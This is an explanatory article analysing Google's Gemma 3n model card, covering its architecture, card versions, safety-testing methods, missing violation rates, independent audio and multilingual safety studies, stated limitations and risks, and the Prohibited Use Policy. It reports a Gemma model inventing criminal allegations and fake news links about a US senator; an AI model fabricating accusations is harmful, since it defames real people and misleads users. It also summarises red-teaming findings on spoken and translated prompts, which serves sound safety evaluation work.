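# Google's Gemma 3n Model Card: Safety Evaluation, Stated Limitations and Comparison with Gemma 3

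## The Gemma 3n models and how their card was published

Gemma 3n is a pair of AI models, E2B and E4B, that Google DeepMind built to run on phones, tablets and laptops. Both take text, images, audio and video as input and produce text. They belong to Gemma, a family of downloadable models based on the same research as Google's commercial Gemini models. Google released a preview on 20 May 2025, during its I/O developer conference, and the full versions on 26 June 2025.

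Google released the models with a model card, a short public document in which a developer describes a model's data, test results, intended uses, limits and risks. Google's *Gemma 3n model card* states that its purpose is to summarise the models' "architecture, capabilities, limitations, and evaluation processes". A model card matters more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone who accepts the licence can download, run and modify. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and change it later. The developer can do neither once thousands of people hold copies of the weights, and anyone who builds on a copy has to judge it largely from what the developer wrote.

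Developers get immediate access to the Gemma 3n models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, once they log in and accept Google's licence. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* describes the licence as one for "responsible commercial use", under which developers may tune the models and put them into their own products.

### Why Google built it

Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) write in *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* that running a model on the device itself lets the user's data stay there and keeps features working without an internet connection. Google designed the architecture with Qualcomm Technologies, MediaTek and Samsung's System LSI business, all makers of phone hardware.

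There was also a product reason, since the same architecture was to power the next version of Gemini Nano, the model that Google builds into Android and Chrome. Gemma 3n gave outside developers an early look at what would reach those platforms later in the year. In August 2025, Chang, Huang and Yan (2025) announced Gemini Nano v3 on the Pixel 10 phones in *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*, without mentioning Gemma 3n. But MatFormer is part of the Gemma 3n design, and a diagram in Google's June developer guide to Gemma 3n includes the label "MatFormer in Nano V3", so v3 is very probably the version that Gonzalez and Shivanna meant.

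### What the "E" in E2B and E4B counts

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and a device normally has to hold all of them in memory to run it. The "E" in E4B and E2B stands for "effective". Effective parameters are those that must be in the memory of the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does the heavy arithmetic) when the model runs. E4B has 8 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion need accelerator memory, and Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025) say in *Introducing Gemma 3n* that it runs in as little as 3 GB. They say that E2B has 5 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion need accelerator memory, and runs in as little as 2 GB.

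Per-Layer Embeddings account for most of the difference. A language model cuts text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called its embedding. An ordinary model does this once, at the input. Gemma 3n has a second, large table that supplies extra information about each token to every layer of the network. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a path that gives each layer information tailored to it straight from the input tokens. The later Google model in that paper reuses the idea but derives the extra input from the main table, which used fewer resources and worked better in that model. Looking up a row in Gemma 3n's second table takes very little computation, so the CPU can do it instead of the accelerator, or the device can keep the data in fast local storage and add it as each layer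 runs.

Google's card does not break down the 8 billion parameters, but the successor models give an idea of the proportions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 2.34 billion parameters in per-layer embeddings and 1.87 billion in the core of the network for the new E2B, out of roughly 5 billion in total. Gemma 4's small models are also labelled E2B and E4B, so anyone looking up a figure should check which generation it belongs to.

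The effective count also depends on which parts of the model the developer switches off. According to Google's overview, E2B loads over 5 billion parameters with standard execution, but 1.91 billion when the developer moves the per-layer embeddings out of memory and skips parameters that the task does not need, such as those for images and sound. So the "2B" seems to describe a model that handles only text. The image encoder has about 300 million parameters and the audio encoder, by the Gemma Team's later count, has 680 million. An app that needs both would load roughly 2.9 billion parameters if both encoders have to sit in the same memory.

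The gigabyte figures also assume quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it takes less memory, at some risk to quality. At full 32-bit precision, each parameter takes four bytes, so four billion parameters would fill 16 GB. Fitting them in 3 GB leaves three-quarters of a byte for each. Google ran the benchmark tests in the card at full precision, so a developer who ships a model quantized to the published memory footprint has no scores for it in the card.

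### One model inside another

MatFormer, short for Matryoshka Transformer, is named after Russian nesting dolls. Google trained E2B as a smaller network inside E4B, optimising both at the same time, so E2B's parameters are a subset of E4B's. Developers can download E2B ready-made, and Sanseviero and Ballantyne say it runs up to twice as fast as E4B.

They can also cut models of sizes in between, using a method Google calls Mix-n-Match. It sets the width of each layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes every token separately, to a value between 8,192 and 16,384 units. It can also leave out some layers. Google published a tool, MatFormer Lab, with settings that Google chose by scoring candidates on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The card has scores only for E2B and E4B, but the developer guide has a chart of MMLU results for the intermediate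 sizes.

In May, Gonzalez and Shivanna described trading quality against speed "on the fly", without hosting separate models. Sanseviero and Ballantyne explain that the architecture allows a running E4B to switch between its large and small paths, but that the software launched in June does not yet do this.

Google gives inconsistent sizes for E2B. The developer guide and Hugging Face's *Gemma 3n fully available in the open-source ecosystem!* (2025) list 5 billion raw parameters, while Google's Hugging Face card for the model lists 6 billion. The overview says "over 5 billion", so the true figure may lie between the two and have been rounded down in one place and up in the other, but Google does not explain the difference. The discrepancy makes no practical difference to memory use, since every page lists about 2 billion effective parameters.

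### The versions of the card

Google published several versions of the Gemma 3n model card, one on its developer site and others on the Hugging Face pages where people download the weights. The text differs slightly between them.

The earliest version of the card accompanied the preview. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n model card* for the E4B preview was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, and a copy of the same text from 31 May 2025 shows that the wording dates from the first days of the preview. The checkpoint (the saved set of weights) on that page accepted text and images but not audio, although further down the page Google described the models as handling audio and video too. According to Google DeepMind's card for a build of E2B made for another of Google's on-device tools, that build accepted only text. Google offered only instruction-tuned weights, which it had trained further to follow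 instructions and safety policies.

The preview card has a table of speed and memory on a Samsung S25 Ultra phone, for a build with 4-bit weights:

| Measure | On the phone's CPU | On its GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt (tokens per second) | 118 | 446 |
| Writing the answer (tokens per second) | 12.8 | 16.1 |
| Time to first token (seconds) | 9.2 | 15.1 |
| Peak ordinary memory (MB) | 3,924 | 5,504 |
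| GPU memory (MB) | 193 | 3,048 |

The 3,048 MB of GPU memory is close to the advertised 3 GB, but the model also used up to 5.5 GB of ordinary memory, which a developer who had read only the advertised figure might not expect. The page's opening line mistakenly calls the E4B model "E2B". The table's file size of 4,201 MB fits E4B, since 8 billion parameters at half a byte each come to about 4,000 MB. An E2B file would be nearer 2,500 or 3,000 MB.

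Google last updated the card on its developer site on 17 June 2025, nine days before the full release, and a copy from June 2026 still has that date. After the preview, Google added pre-trained weights to the description, meaning the model after training on raw data but before any training to follow instructions. It also removed the phone table and a couple of sentences about how well Gemma suits laptops and desktops.

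On the launch card for E4B, Google made the same changes, announced audio support, and added sample code and a short description of the architecture. A later on-device build has its own card, which still includes speed tables. On that card, Google DeepMind kept the preview wording, which mentions only instruction-tuned weights, and added new measurements. For example, E4B generated about 9 tokens per second on either processor of a Samsung S24 Ultra.

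| Version of the card | Date | Input the weights accept | Weights described | Speed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, preview of E4B | copy of 31 May 2025 | text, images | instruction-tuned | yes |
| Google, developer site | updated 17 June 2025 | text, images, video, audio | pre-trained and instruction-tuned | no |
| Google, launch of E4B | full release, June 2025 | text, images, video, audio | pre-trained and instruction-tuned | no |
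| Google DeepMind, later on-device build | copy of August 2026 | text, images, audio | instruction-tuned | yes |

Every version of the card has identical safety text and benchmark scores. This is a little odd for the preview. Its card already had scores for pre-trained models that nobody outside Google could download, and its safety results already covered audio prompts, which the public checkpoint could not accept. Perhaps Google had finished testing the final models by May and nothing changed afterwards, or perhaps it wrote the text once and did not update it. The card gives no test dates or version numbers for the tested weights, so readers cannot tell which.

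### What the card contains

The developer-site card opens with links to the terms of use and to further documentation. Six parts follow, in this order:

1. Model Information: a description, the inputs and outputs, and a citation.
2. Model Data: the training dataset and how Google cleaned it.
3. Implementation Information: hardware and software.
4. Evaluation: the benchmark results.
5. Ethics and Safety: how Google tested for harmful output, and the results.
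6. Usage and Limitations: intended uses, limitations, ethical considerations and risks, and benefits.

According to the technical details at the top of the card, the models handle up to 32,000 tokens at a time, input and output combined. Each image becomes 256 tokens, whatever its resolution, and each second of audio becomes 6.25 tokens.

The card has less detail on the training data. Google reports about 11 trillion tokens, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and lists five kinds of material: web documents, code, mathematics, images and audio. It explains in a sentence why each is useful, for example that code helps a model learn the patterns of programming languages. Google doesn't name individual sources or give proportions, so readers can't tell how much of the data is speech or how much is English. In the card, Google puts the number of languages in the training data at over 140. Sanseviero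 and Ballantyne add that the models support 140 languages for text but 35 for work involving images or sound, a distinction missing from the card.

Google describes its data filtering under three headings. It filtered for child sexual abuse material at several stages of data preparation, used automated techniques to remove "certain personal information and other sensitive data", and filtered for quality and safety in line with its own policies, which the card links to. Google does not say how much material each step removed, which kinds of personal information it targeted or how often the filters missed something. These gaps matter most for the pre-trained weights, because filtering is the only safety measure the card describes for them. The card also doesn't describe the data or method used for instruction tuning. The only information on that is one line in the preview announcement, where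 Gonzalez and Shivanna mention fine-tuning to match Google's safety policies, and a promise of a technical report.

The hardware section lists three types of Google's TPU chips and explains at some length why TPUs are good for training. It does not give the number of chips, the training time or the energy used.

The benchmark tables have 29 rows, 11 for the pre-trained models and 18 for the instruction-tuned ones. E4B beats E2B in 26 of them, usually by a moderate margin. For example, it scores 64.9 against 60.1 on MMLU and 75.0 against 66.5 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the two models score 23.7 and 24.8, about what guessing would produce. Under "Benefits", at the end of the card, Google writes that the models outperform open models of comparable size on these benchmarks. Readers cannot check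 that claim from the card alone, because the tables include no earlier Gemma models and no models from other companies.

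## How Google tested the models for safety and what the card reports

Google covers safety testing in a few hundred words near the end of the card. Most of that text describes the process, and one four-sentence paragraph gives the results. Unlike the benchmark section, this part has no tables.

### From development tests to release review

Google tested the models in two stages. During development, it ran structured evaluations and internal red-teaming. The card has no definition of a structured evaluation, but the term normally means giving every version of a model the same prompts and scoring the answers the same way, which shows whether a new version is better or worse than the last. A fixed set of prompts only catches problems that its writers thought of. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output, and they can follow up a weakness as soon as they find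 one.

Several teams did the red-teaming, each with its own goals and measures for human evaluation. A single team might keep trying the same few ideas, so using several lowers the risk of missing something. But results scored in different ways are hard to combine into one figure. This may partly explain why the card has no figures, although it doesn't explain why there are none from the structured tests.

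The card lists three categories of test:

- **Child safety:** sexual abuse and exploitation of children.
- **Content safety:** harassment, violence and gore, and hate speech.
- **Representational harms:** bias, stereotyping, and harmful associations or inaccuracies.

Google introduces the list with the word "including", so it may have tested other categories too.

In the second stage, people outside the model team ran what Google calls assurance evaluations, which inform the decision about release. Testing involves many judgement calls, such as whether a borderline answer counts as a violation, and separate testers have less reason to be lenient than a team that has spent months on a model and usually wants to ship it. Google describes these evaluations as "arms-length", using the quotation marks itself, but the testers still work for Google, and the card mentions no outside testers.

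The assurance testers also keep their prompts secret from the model team. If the developers saw the prompts, they might train the model on them, even by accident. The model would then overfit, meaning it would do well on those prompts but still be just as likely to give harmful answers to others.

For the same reason, the model team receives only high-level findings. It might learn that the model did badly on harassment, for example, but not which prompts the model failed on, so it has to improve the model's handling of harassment in general. This protection weakens with repetition, because a team that gets feedback on successive versions can gradually adapt a model to prompts the team has never seen. Google does not say how many rounds of feedback there were.

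Google reports notable results to its Responsibility & Safety Council as part of the release review, so people outside the model team can learn about bad results. Google does not explain who decides which results are notable or what result would delay a release.

### What the results paragraph claims

Google begins by reporting "safe levels of performance" in all three categories "relative to previous Gemma models". Doing at least as well as earlier models doesn't mean that the model rarely produces harmful answers, which is what a safe level would mean. Google doesn't name the earlier models or give their results.

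*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) found Gemma 3 less robust than Gemma 2 in every run, but the study had too few runs to establish statistical significance and did not include Gemma 3n. If that pattern is real, beating Gemma 3 would be an easier test than beating Gemma 2.

The card also reports that the models produced "minimal policy violations". The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* again reports minimal violations, but it also reports "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and it names Gemma 3n among the models that Gemma 4 significantly outperforms. So either Gemma 3n still produced enough violations to leave room for a major improvement, or the improvement was large only relative to an already small number of violations.

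It is also unclear at what stage Google counted the violations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the larger Gemini models, describes a manual review of the answers that automated tests had flagged. The reviewers concluded that the apparent losses in safety were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". If Google did the same for Gemma 3n, "minimal" could describe either the automated count or the number left after review, which might be much smaller.

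Google claims "significant improvements" over earlier Gemma models, but only for high-severity violations. It doesn't define high severity or report whether milder violations also became rarer. "Significant" may not mean statistically significant, since the card contains no statistical test.

The card also doesn't mention refusals. A model could avoid all violations by refusing every request, but it would be useless. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, therefore also scored each model on harmless versions of the harmful prompts. For Gemma 4, Google does report that it kept unjustified refusals low.

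Google ran all the tests without safety filters, which are separate programs that block harmful inputs to a model or harmful outputs from it. This was the right way to test an open-weight model, because the weights do not come with a filter and many people will run them without one. The results therefore describe the model alone, and a developer who adds a good filter should see fewer violations than Google did, at least on similar prompts.

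### Why an improvement does not give a rate

The figure missing from all these claims is the policy violation rate, the share of a model's answers to test prompts that break the developer's content policies:

violation rate = answers judged to break the policies ÷ all answers judged

*N-GLARE* (2025), a paper on measuring model safety, has the same fraction under the name "unsafe rate". An improvement on an earlier model is a second fraction, built from two of these rates:

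relative improvement = (old rate − new rate) ÷ old rate

Anyone who knows the relative improvement and the old rate can work out the new one. Google gives neither, so the new rate could be almost anything. The numbers in this table are invented to show the problem:

| Invented case | Violations by the old model | Violations by the new model | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 75% |
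| B | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 75% |
| C | 4 of 100 (4%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 75% |

A company could truthfully announce a 75% improvement in all three cases. But in case B, one answer in ten still breaks the policies, which would be unacceptable in most consumer apps. Case C has the same rates as case A but uses fewer prompts, so the two models it compares differ by only three answers, which could easily happen by chance.

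Even a published violation rate would be hard to interpret without knowing where the prompts came from and who or what judged the answers, since both affect the count. A rate of 1% is good if skilled red-teamers wrote the prompts but poor if they were ordinary questions from users.

### Inputs, languages, sizes and precision

Google's account of what the tests covered has several gaps:

| Aspect | What Google reports about the safety tests | What is missing |
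|---|---|---|
| Text and images | in the category descriptions and the results | number of prompts |
| Audio | in the results only | the categories tested, and the version of the model |
| Video | nothing | everything |
| Language | "primarily English" | the other languages and their share |
| Model size | "across all model sizes" | separate results for E2B and E4B, and any for sizes in between |
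| Precision | nothing | whether Google tested any quantized version |

The audio claim is the hardest to make sense of. Google reports minimal violations for audio prompts, but it describes all three categories as tests with text and image prompts. It made the same claim about audio for the preview, whose public checkpoint could not accept sound.

The charitable explanation, which the card neither confirms nor rules out, is that Google tested an internal version that could already process sound. Such a version probably existed, because Google wrote on the preview page that it was working to roll out the full multimodal features within weeks. The category descriptions might then be left over from the documentation for Gemma 3, which takes no audio.

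Results from text prompts are an unreliable substitute for audio tests. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) compared written and spoken versions of the same requests. Models still refused most openly harmful requests in spoken form, and the Gemini models refused even more often. But when the warning sign was in the sound itself, the models responded safely much less often than when the transcript stated it.

The effect of speech also varies by model. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports unsafe rates for written prompts and for the same prompts spoken with different emotions. The rate for Typhoon-audio rose from 45% with text to an average of 68% with speech, while the rate for DeSTA2.5-Audio fell from 2.9% to 0.7%.

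Language is the only gap that Google names as a limitation. It matters because Google offers the models to developers everywhere, and other open models have done worse outside English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The sample is small and no Yoruba speaker checked the machine-generated labels for Yoruba, but the test shows that a model can give safe answers in English and unsafe ones in other languages.

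Newer Gemma models have the problem too. In one test in *How I Aligned Your Model*, several models, including the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, gave harmful answers to translated prompts 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight systems, again including Gemma 4, on speech in five languages. They gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other languages. *RedVox* also counted answers that were safe only because the system had misunderstood the request. A small model that misunderstands speech in some languages might look safe in a test for that reason, so testers who find a low violation rate for audio would need to check that the model had understood the prompts.

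Gemma 2, an earlier model in the family, was tested more broadly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise that tested Gemma 2 and Mistral Large in ten languages and five categories, including privacy and violent crime. An AI model judged the answers, and human annotators checked its verdicts.

Google's phrase "across all model sizes" presumably refers to E2B and E4B, but a single statement about both doesn't show whether they differ. *SSP-Bench* (2026) includes results for four sizes of Gemma 3 on the same safety prompts. The unsafe rate was 6.2% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 8.6% for 4 billion, 15.6% for 12 billion and 14.5% for 27 billion. The smaller models did better, perhaps because they were less able to give a harmful answer. If Gemma 3n follows the same pattern, E2B would be safer than E4B, but the nested design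 might change that.

Developers can also use Mix-n-Match to make models sized between E2B and E4B. On the launch card, Google offers "a spectrum of custom-sized models" but gives no safety results for them. Their violation rates are probably close to those of E2B and E4B, since they share most of their parameters with both. But this is only a guess, and in the Gemma 3 results the 12-billion-parameter model did worse than both the next smaller and next larger models.

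Google also doesn't give the precision of the weights used in the safety tests, though it does for the capability benchmarks, and many phone apps will use weights quantized to 4 bits. The card for Google's later on-device build, which has 4-bit weights, includes the same safety paragraph. A reader could easily assume that Google tested that build for safety, and it may have, but the paragraph doesn't mention quantization.

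### Independent tests of Gemma 3n

Most of the outside evidence comes from the AI Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of failures and test results for AI systems. Its entries from March 2026 cover the instruction-tuned E4B model, running on the servers of a cloud company called Together AI. AVID (2026) lists 256 passes out of 256 in a test of whether the model would continue contentious terms. That entry and the others in this table give the results of automated tests, in which software sends the prompts and scores the answers:

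| Subject of the test | Answers | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing contentious terms | 256 | 256 | 100% |
| Sexual content | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Malicious code, first test | 120 | 118 | 98.3% |
| Malicious code, second test | 56 | 40 | 71.4% |
| Misleading claims, first detector | 150 | 117 | 78.0% |
| Misleading claims, second detector | 150 | 15 | 10.0% |

The two scores of 100% are based on very different numbers of answers. The first test had 256, and if they are independent of one another, the true failure rate is very likely below about 1.2%. The sexual content score from AVID is based on a single answer, so it provides almost no information about the true failure rate.

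AVID has entries for two tests of malicious code, a subject outside the three categories in Google's card. The model passed one test almost every time but failed the other 16 times out of 56. The name of the second test's detector, "AnyCode", suggests that it flags any answer containing code, which would count harmless code as a failure. Someone would have to read the 16 answers to tell how many were dangerous.

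The test on misleading claims measured whether the model would push back against false statements. AVID gives scores from several automated detectors for the same 150 answers, and the pass rate is 78% according to one and 10% according to another. A developer could make the same model look good or terrible at this task by choosing a different detector, which is another reason readers need Google's method to interpret its word "minimal".

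In another entry relevant to representational harms, AVID reports that E4B scored 70.8% (standard error 0.7 percentage points) on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias in an American, English-language setting. The entry does not list the number of questions, but the standard error implies roughly 4,000, which is a large enough sample. The score is still hard to interpret because it counts every wrong answer, and a model can answer wrongly because of poor reading as well as social bias.

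The closest independent result on audio comes from *AudioGuard* (2026), which tested how well Gemma 3n detects harmful audio, not how safely it answers requests. The model scored 0.801 on speech in an evaluation limited to content that a transcript can capture. When it had to judge from the sound alone, its accuracy was 0.194 on speech and 0.362 on other sounds. OpenAI's GPT-Audio also did badly on the sound-only test, with 0.289 and 0.452, so the task is hard for much larger systems too. These scores are relevant to developers who plan to use Gemma 3n to moderate voice messages, but they don't include a violation rate for spoken requests to the model, which is what Google's audio claim is about.

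## The limitations and risks the card states, and what it leaves to developers

In the last part of the card, Google lists what the models are for and where they may fail. The intended uses include writing, chatbots, summaries, transcription, language learning and research. Google then names five limitations:

1. Training data: biases or gaps in the data carry over into the answers, and the scope of the data determines which subjects the model handles well.
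2. Context and task complexity: the model does better with clear instructions than with open-ended or highly complex tasks. More context generally helps, up to a point.
3. Language nuance: the model may miss subtle meanings, sarcasm and figurative language.
4. Factual accuracy: the model is not a knowledge base and may give incorrect or outdated statements.
5. Common sense: the model relies on statistical patterns and may fail to apply common sense in some situations.

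The listed limitations are accurate, but they would apply to almost any language model. None concerns phones, sound, images or the difference between E2B and E4B, and Google doesn't estimate how often these failures happen. The list is still useful to someone who has never built anything with a language model. That person might otherwise take the intended use "knowledge exploration", which includes answering questions about specific topics, as a promise that the answers are right.

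### Limits that show up in the benchmark tables

Google doesn't connect the five limitations to its benchmark scores, but several scores are relevant to them. For factual accuracy, the pre-trained E4B scores 70.2 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, but only 20.9 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google's search engine. For common sense, it scores 50.0 on SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations with three options per question, where guessing would give about 33. For complex tasks, the instruction-tuned E4B solves 11.6% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students.

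The multilingual scores look even worse, but they are hard to interpret. MMLU tests general knowledge in English, with four options per question. OpenAI's MMMLU is a human translation of MMLU into 14 languages, and Global-MMLU covers 42 languages. MMLU-Pro is a harder English test with up to ten options per question, and MMLU-ProX is its multilingual version.

| Test | Language | Score from guessing | E2B | E4B |
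|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English | 25 | 60.1 | 64.9 |
| Global-MMLU | many | 25 | 55.1 | 60.3 |
| OpenAI's MMMLU | many | 25 | 22.3 | 35.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | English | just over 10 | 40.5 | 50.6 |
| MMLU-ProX | many | just over 10 | 8.1 | 19.9 |

E4B scores 19.9 on MMLU-ProX, a steep drop from its 50.6 on MMLU-Pro, which is the fair comparison. Its 64.9 on MMLU isn't comparable because MMLU-ProX has harder questions with more options. A reader could easily miss this, since Google labels the test "MMLU (ProX)" and links to the paper on the original MMLU.

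E2B scores lower on both MMMLU and MMLU-ProX than it would by guessing at random, so it probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, for example by writing an explanation instead of choosing a letter. That would also help explain why E4B scores 35.6 on one translation of MMLU and 60.3 on another. If so, the low scores exaggerate how much knowledge the models lose outside English, but the unreadable answers would still be a problem for a developer whose app needs a fixed format.

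Both models score low on ECLeKTic, 2.5 for E2B and 1.9 for E4B. This benchmark measures whether a model can carry knowledge across languages, using questions in one language about facts that Wikipedia covers only in another. A developer serving speakers of a particular language should test the model in that language, especially because Google's safety tests were mostly in English.

### Precision, audio and images

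The benchmark scores come from full-precision weights (float32), while the preview build for phones had 4-bit weights. Storing weights in 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, which loses information.

The loss of quality from quantization may be small. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes the effect as minimal for that generation, but Google had trained those quantized versions to tolerate the lower precision. The Gemma 3n card mentions no such training.

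The phone measurements also cover only short exchanges. Google used a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer, with working memory set aside for 4,096 tokens. That is an eighth of the advertised context, so an app that handles long documents would need more memory than the preview table lists.

The card doesn't mention that the software at launch limited audio clips to 30 seconds, and this omission can mislead developers. At 6.25 tokens per second, a context of 32,000 tokens would hold about 85 minutes of sound, while a 30-second clip uses under 190 tokens. Sanseviero and Ballantyne, who explain the limit, call it "not a fundamental limitation" because the encoder can process a continuous stream, but handling long recordings would take additional training. At launch, a developer building a tool to transcribe meetings therefore had to cut each recording into pieces.

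All 29 rows of the benchmark tables test text. Google published image scores for Gemma 3, but this card has none for images or audio, although both are central to what Gemma 3n offers. Some audio scores appeared a year later, in July 2026, when Google used Gemma 3n as a baseline in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. They are BLEU scores for translating speech into English. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100:

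| Spoken language | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 39.2 | 43.7 |
| Spanish | 39.9 | 41.8 |
| Italian | 38.5 | 40.4 |
| German | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| French | 35.7 | 38.4 |
| Japanese | 17.7 | 22.3 |
| Chinese | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| Average | 31.6 | 34.7 |

E4B's score for Chinese is less than half its score for Spanish. The average doesn't show this difference, which would have mattered to a developer choosing a model for Chinese speakers in 2025. In the launch guide, Sanseviero and Ballantyne named Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese as strong languages, but they gave no figures and named no weak languages. The later test prompted the models to transcribe the speech before translating it, as the launch guide recommends. An app that asks for a translation directly may do worse.

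### Four risks and who handles them

Google lists four risks separately from the limitations and gives mitigations for each. It handles some of these mitigations itself and asks developers to handle others.

| Risk | What Google did | What Google asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetuating bias | processed the training data and tested for representational harms | keep monitoring the model with metrics and human review, and explore ways to reduce bias |
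| Harmful content | filtered the training data and tested the model against its content policies | add safeguards that suit their product and its uses |
| Malicious misuse | published a use policy and educational resources, and provided ways to report misuse | follow the policy and help educate users |
| Privacy violations | filtered certain personal information out of the training data | comply with privacy law and use privacy-preserving techniques |

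Google took most of its own measures before release and leaves most of the remaining work to developers. It encourages them to add "appropriate" safeguards but sets no minimum, so a developer who adds a word filter and one who adds a carefully tested classifier could both claim to have followed the card.

The privacy row covers two problems. Filtering the training data makes the model less likely to repeat a stranger's phone number, but it doesn't protect what users type into an app. That protection depends on how the developer stores and transmits the data.

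Google's list of risks covers misinformation that people misuse a model to produce. The card treats false statements that the model makes up unprompted as a limitation and offers no specific mitigation for them.

### Why the division matters for a model that runs offline

Google can't monitor or change a downloaded copy of Gemma 3n, so it can't screen the prompts and answers. Anyone who wants a filter has to build it into the app, where it uses memory and battery that the model also needs. Google's channels for reporting misuse help only if someone notices the misuse and knows that Gemma was involved.

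Google asks developers to monitor the model continuously, but they can't see how it behaves in an offline app unless they collect users' conversations, which would undo much of the privacy benefit of running offline. As a compromise, developers could test each release thoroughly and let users choose to report bad answers.

Under its *Gemma Terms of Use*, which list Gemma 3n, Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. It can also end the agreement with anyone who breaks them, and that person must then delete every copy. But the terms describe no technical means of reaching a copy on someone else's device, so in practice Google would have to find the offender and perhaps go to court. The terms also make users solely responsible for the model's outputs.

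There is a good case for leaving these decisions to developers. Running the model locally keeps a medical question or a private photograph on the user's phone. Developers also know what their app is for, which Google can't. A filter strict enough for a children's maths tutor would make a sexual-health app useless. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) makes the similar point that people can modify open technology to fit their own use.

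That argument works better for choosing safeguards than for measuring the model's basic behaviour. A small company knows its users better than Google does, but it can't easily repeat Google's child-safety tests, and in most countries it can't legally possess the images that some of those tests might require. It could choose safeguards better if Google published its failure rates.

### The AI Studio case

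In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and supplied links to fake news articles, according to her office's press release, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* (2025) reports that Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after she wrote to its chief executive. VentureBeat reported that Google announced the removal on 31 October, saying it was "to prevent confusion", and that developers kept access through its programming interface.

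VentureBeat identifies the model as Gemma 3, and the senator's press release doesn't specify a version. Neither mentions Gemma 3n, so the case is not evidence of how often Gemma 3n invents facts. But it shows that the card's mild phrase "incorrect or outdated factual statements" can cover serious failures.

According to the senator, Google replied that such errors are inherent to all large language models. She answered that Gemini, Google's consumer model, did not invent allegations when asked the same question. Her comparison shows that Google can prevent this answer in a hosted product, but not that a much smaller model could avoid it on its own. Gemini may have been better trained, or Google may have added external safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. She also objected that removing Gemma from one website did nothing about the copies developers already had, and that objection is harder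 to answer.

Google's *Intended Use Statement* now describes Gemma as "not a finished product" and makes users responsible for adapting it and deploying it safely. The page was last updated on 1 April 2026 but has no date of first publication, so it is unclear whether Google published it in response to the complaint.

### The Prohibited Use Policy

For misuse, the card refers developers to a separate list of banned uses, which the licence makes binding. The 21 February 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which is over a year older than Gemma 3n, bans uses that violate other people's rights, dangerous or illegal activities, content that harms people, and deception. It also bans sexually explicit material, except for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes.

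Some of the bans could apply to well-meaning developers. One covers automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in areas such as lending, hiring, housing and healthcare. Another covers attempts to get around safety filters or to deliberately make the model break the policy. Read literally, this includes developers red-teaming their own apps, since the policy has no exception for safety testing. Google is unlikely to enforce it that way, because it asks developers to build safeguards, and they can't build good ones without trying to break them.

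The policy also bans defamatory content, but lists it under content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". The ban is therefore aimed at people who set out to defame someone, and is little help when a model invents an accusation in reply to an honest question.

Developers who distribute the model must include the use restrictions in their own agreements and give recipients a copy of Google's terms. This requirement gives Google a claim against a careless distributor, but it won't deter a scammer who runs the model on their own computer.

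### What distributors keep

Many developers get the model from another company and never visit Google's page. NVIDIA's *Gemma 3n e4b-it Overview* reproduces the benchmarks, the safety results, the five limitations and the four risks. NVIDIA also tells developers to make sure the model meets their industry's requirements and to address "unforeseen product misuse", which leaves them a little more of the work without adding any test results. NVIDIA's sample code loads the model at 16-bit precision, while the benchmark scores on the same page come from float32.

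Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers, left out more. A January 2026 copy of its Gemma 3n page includes the benchmarks, the intended uses and the safety paragraph, with its claim of "minimal policy violations". Under "Usage and Limitations", Ollama kept Google's sentence that the models have limitations users should know about, but listed only the uses. The page omits the five limitations, the four risks and the link to the Prohibited Use Policy. Ollama may supply the licence with the download, but someone who read only the page would see Google's favourable safety results without its warnings.

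## How the card compares with the Gemma 3 documentation

Google released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025, ten weeks before the Gemma 3n preview. It comes in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and all but the smallest accept images as well as text. Google documented it in a model card and a technical report.

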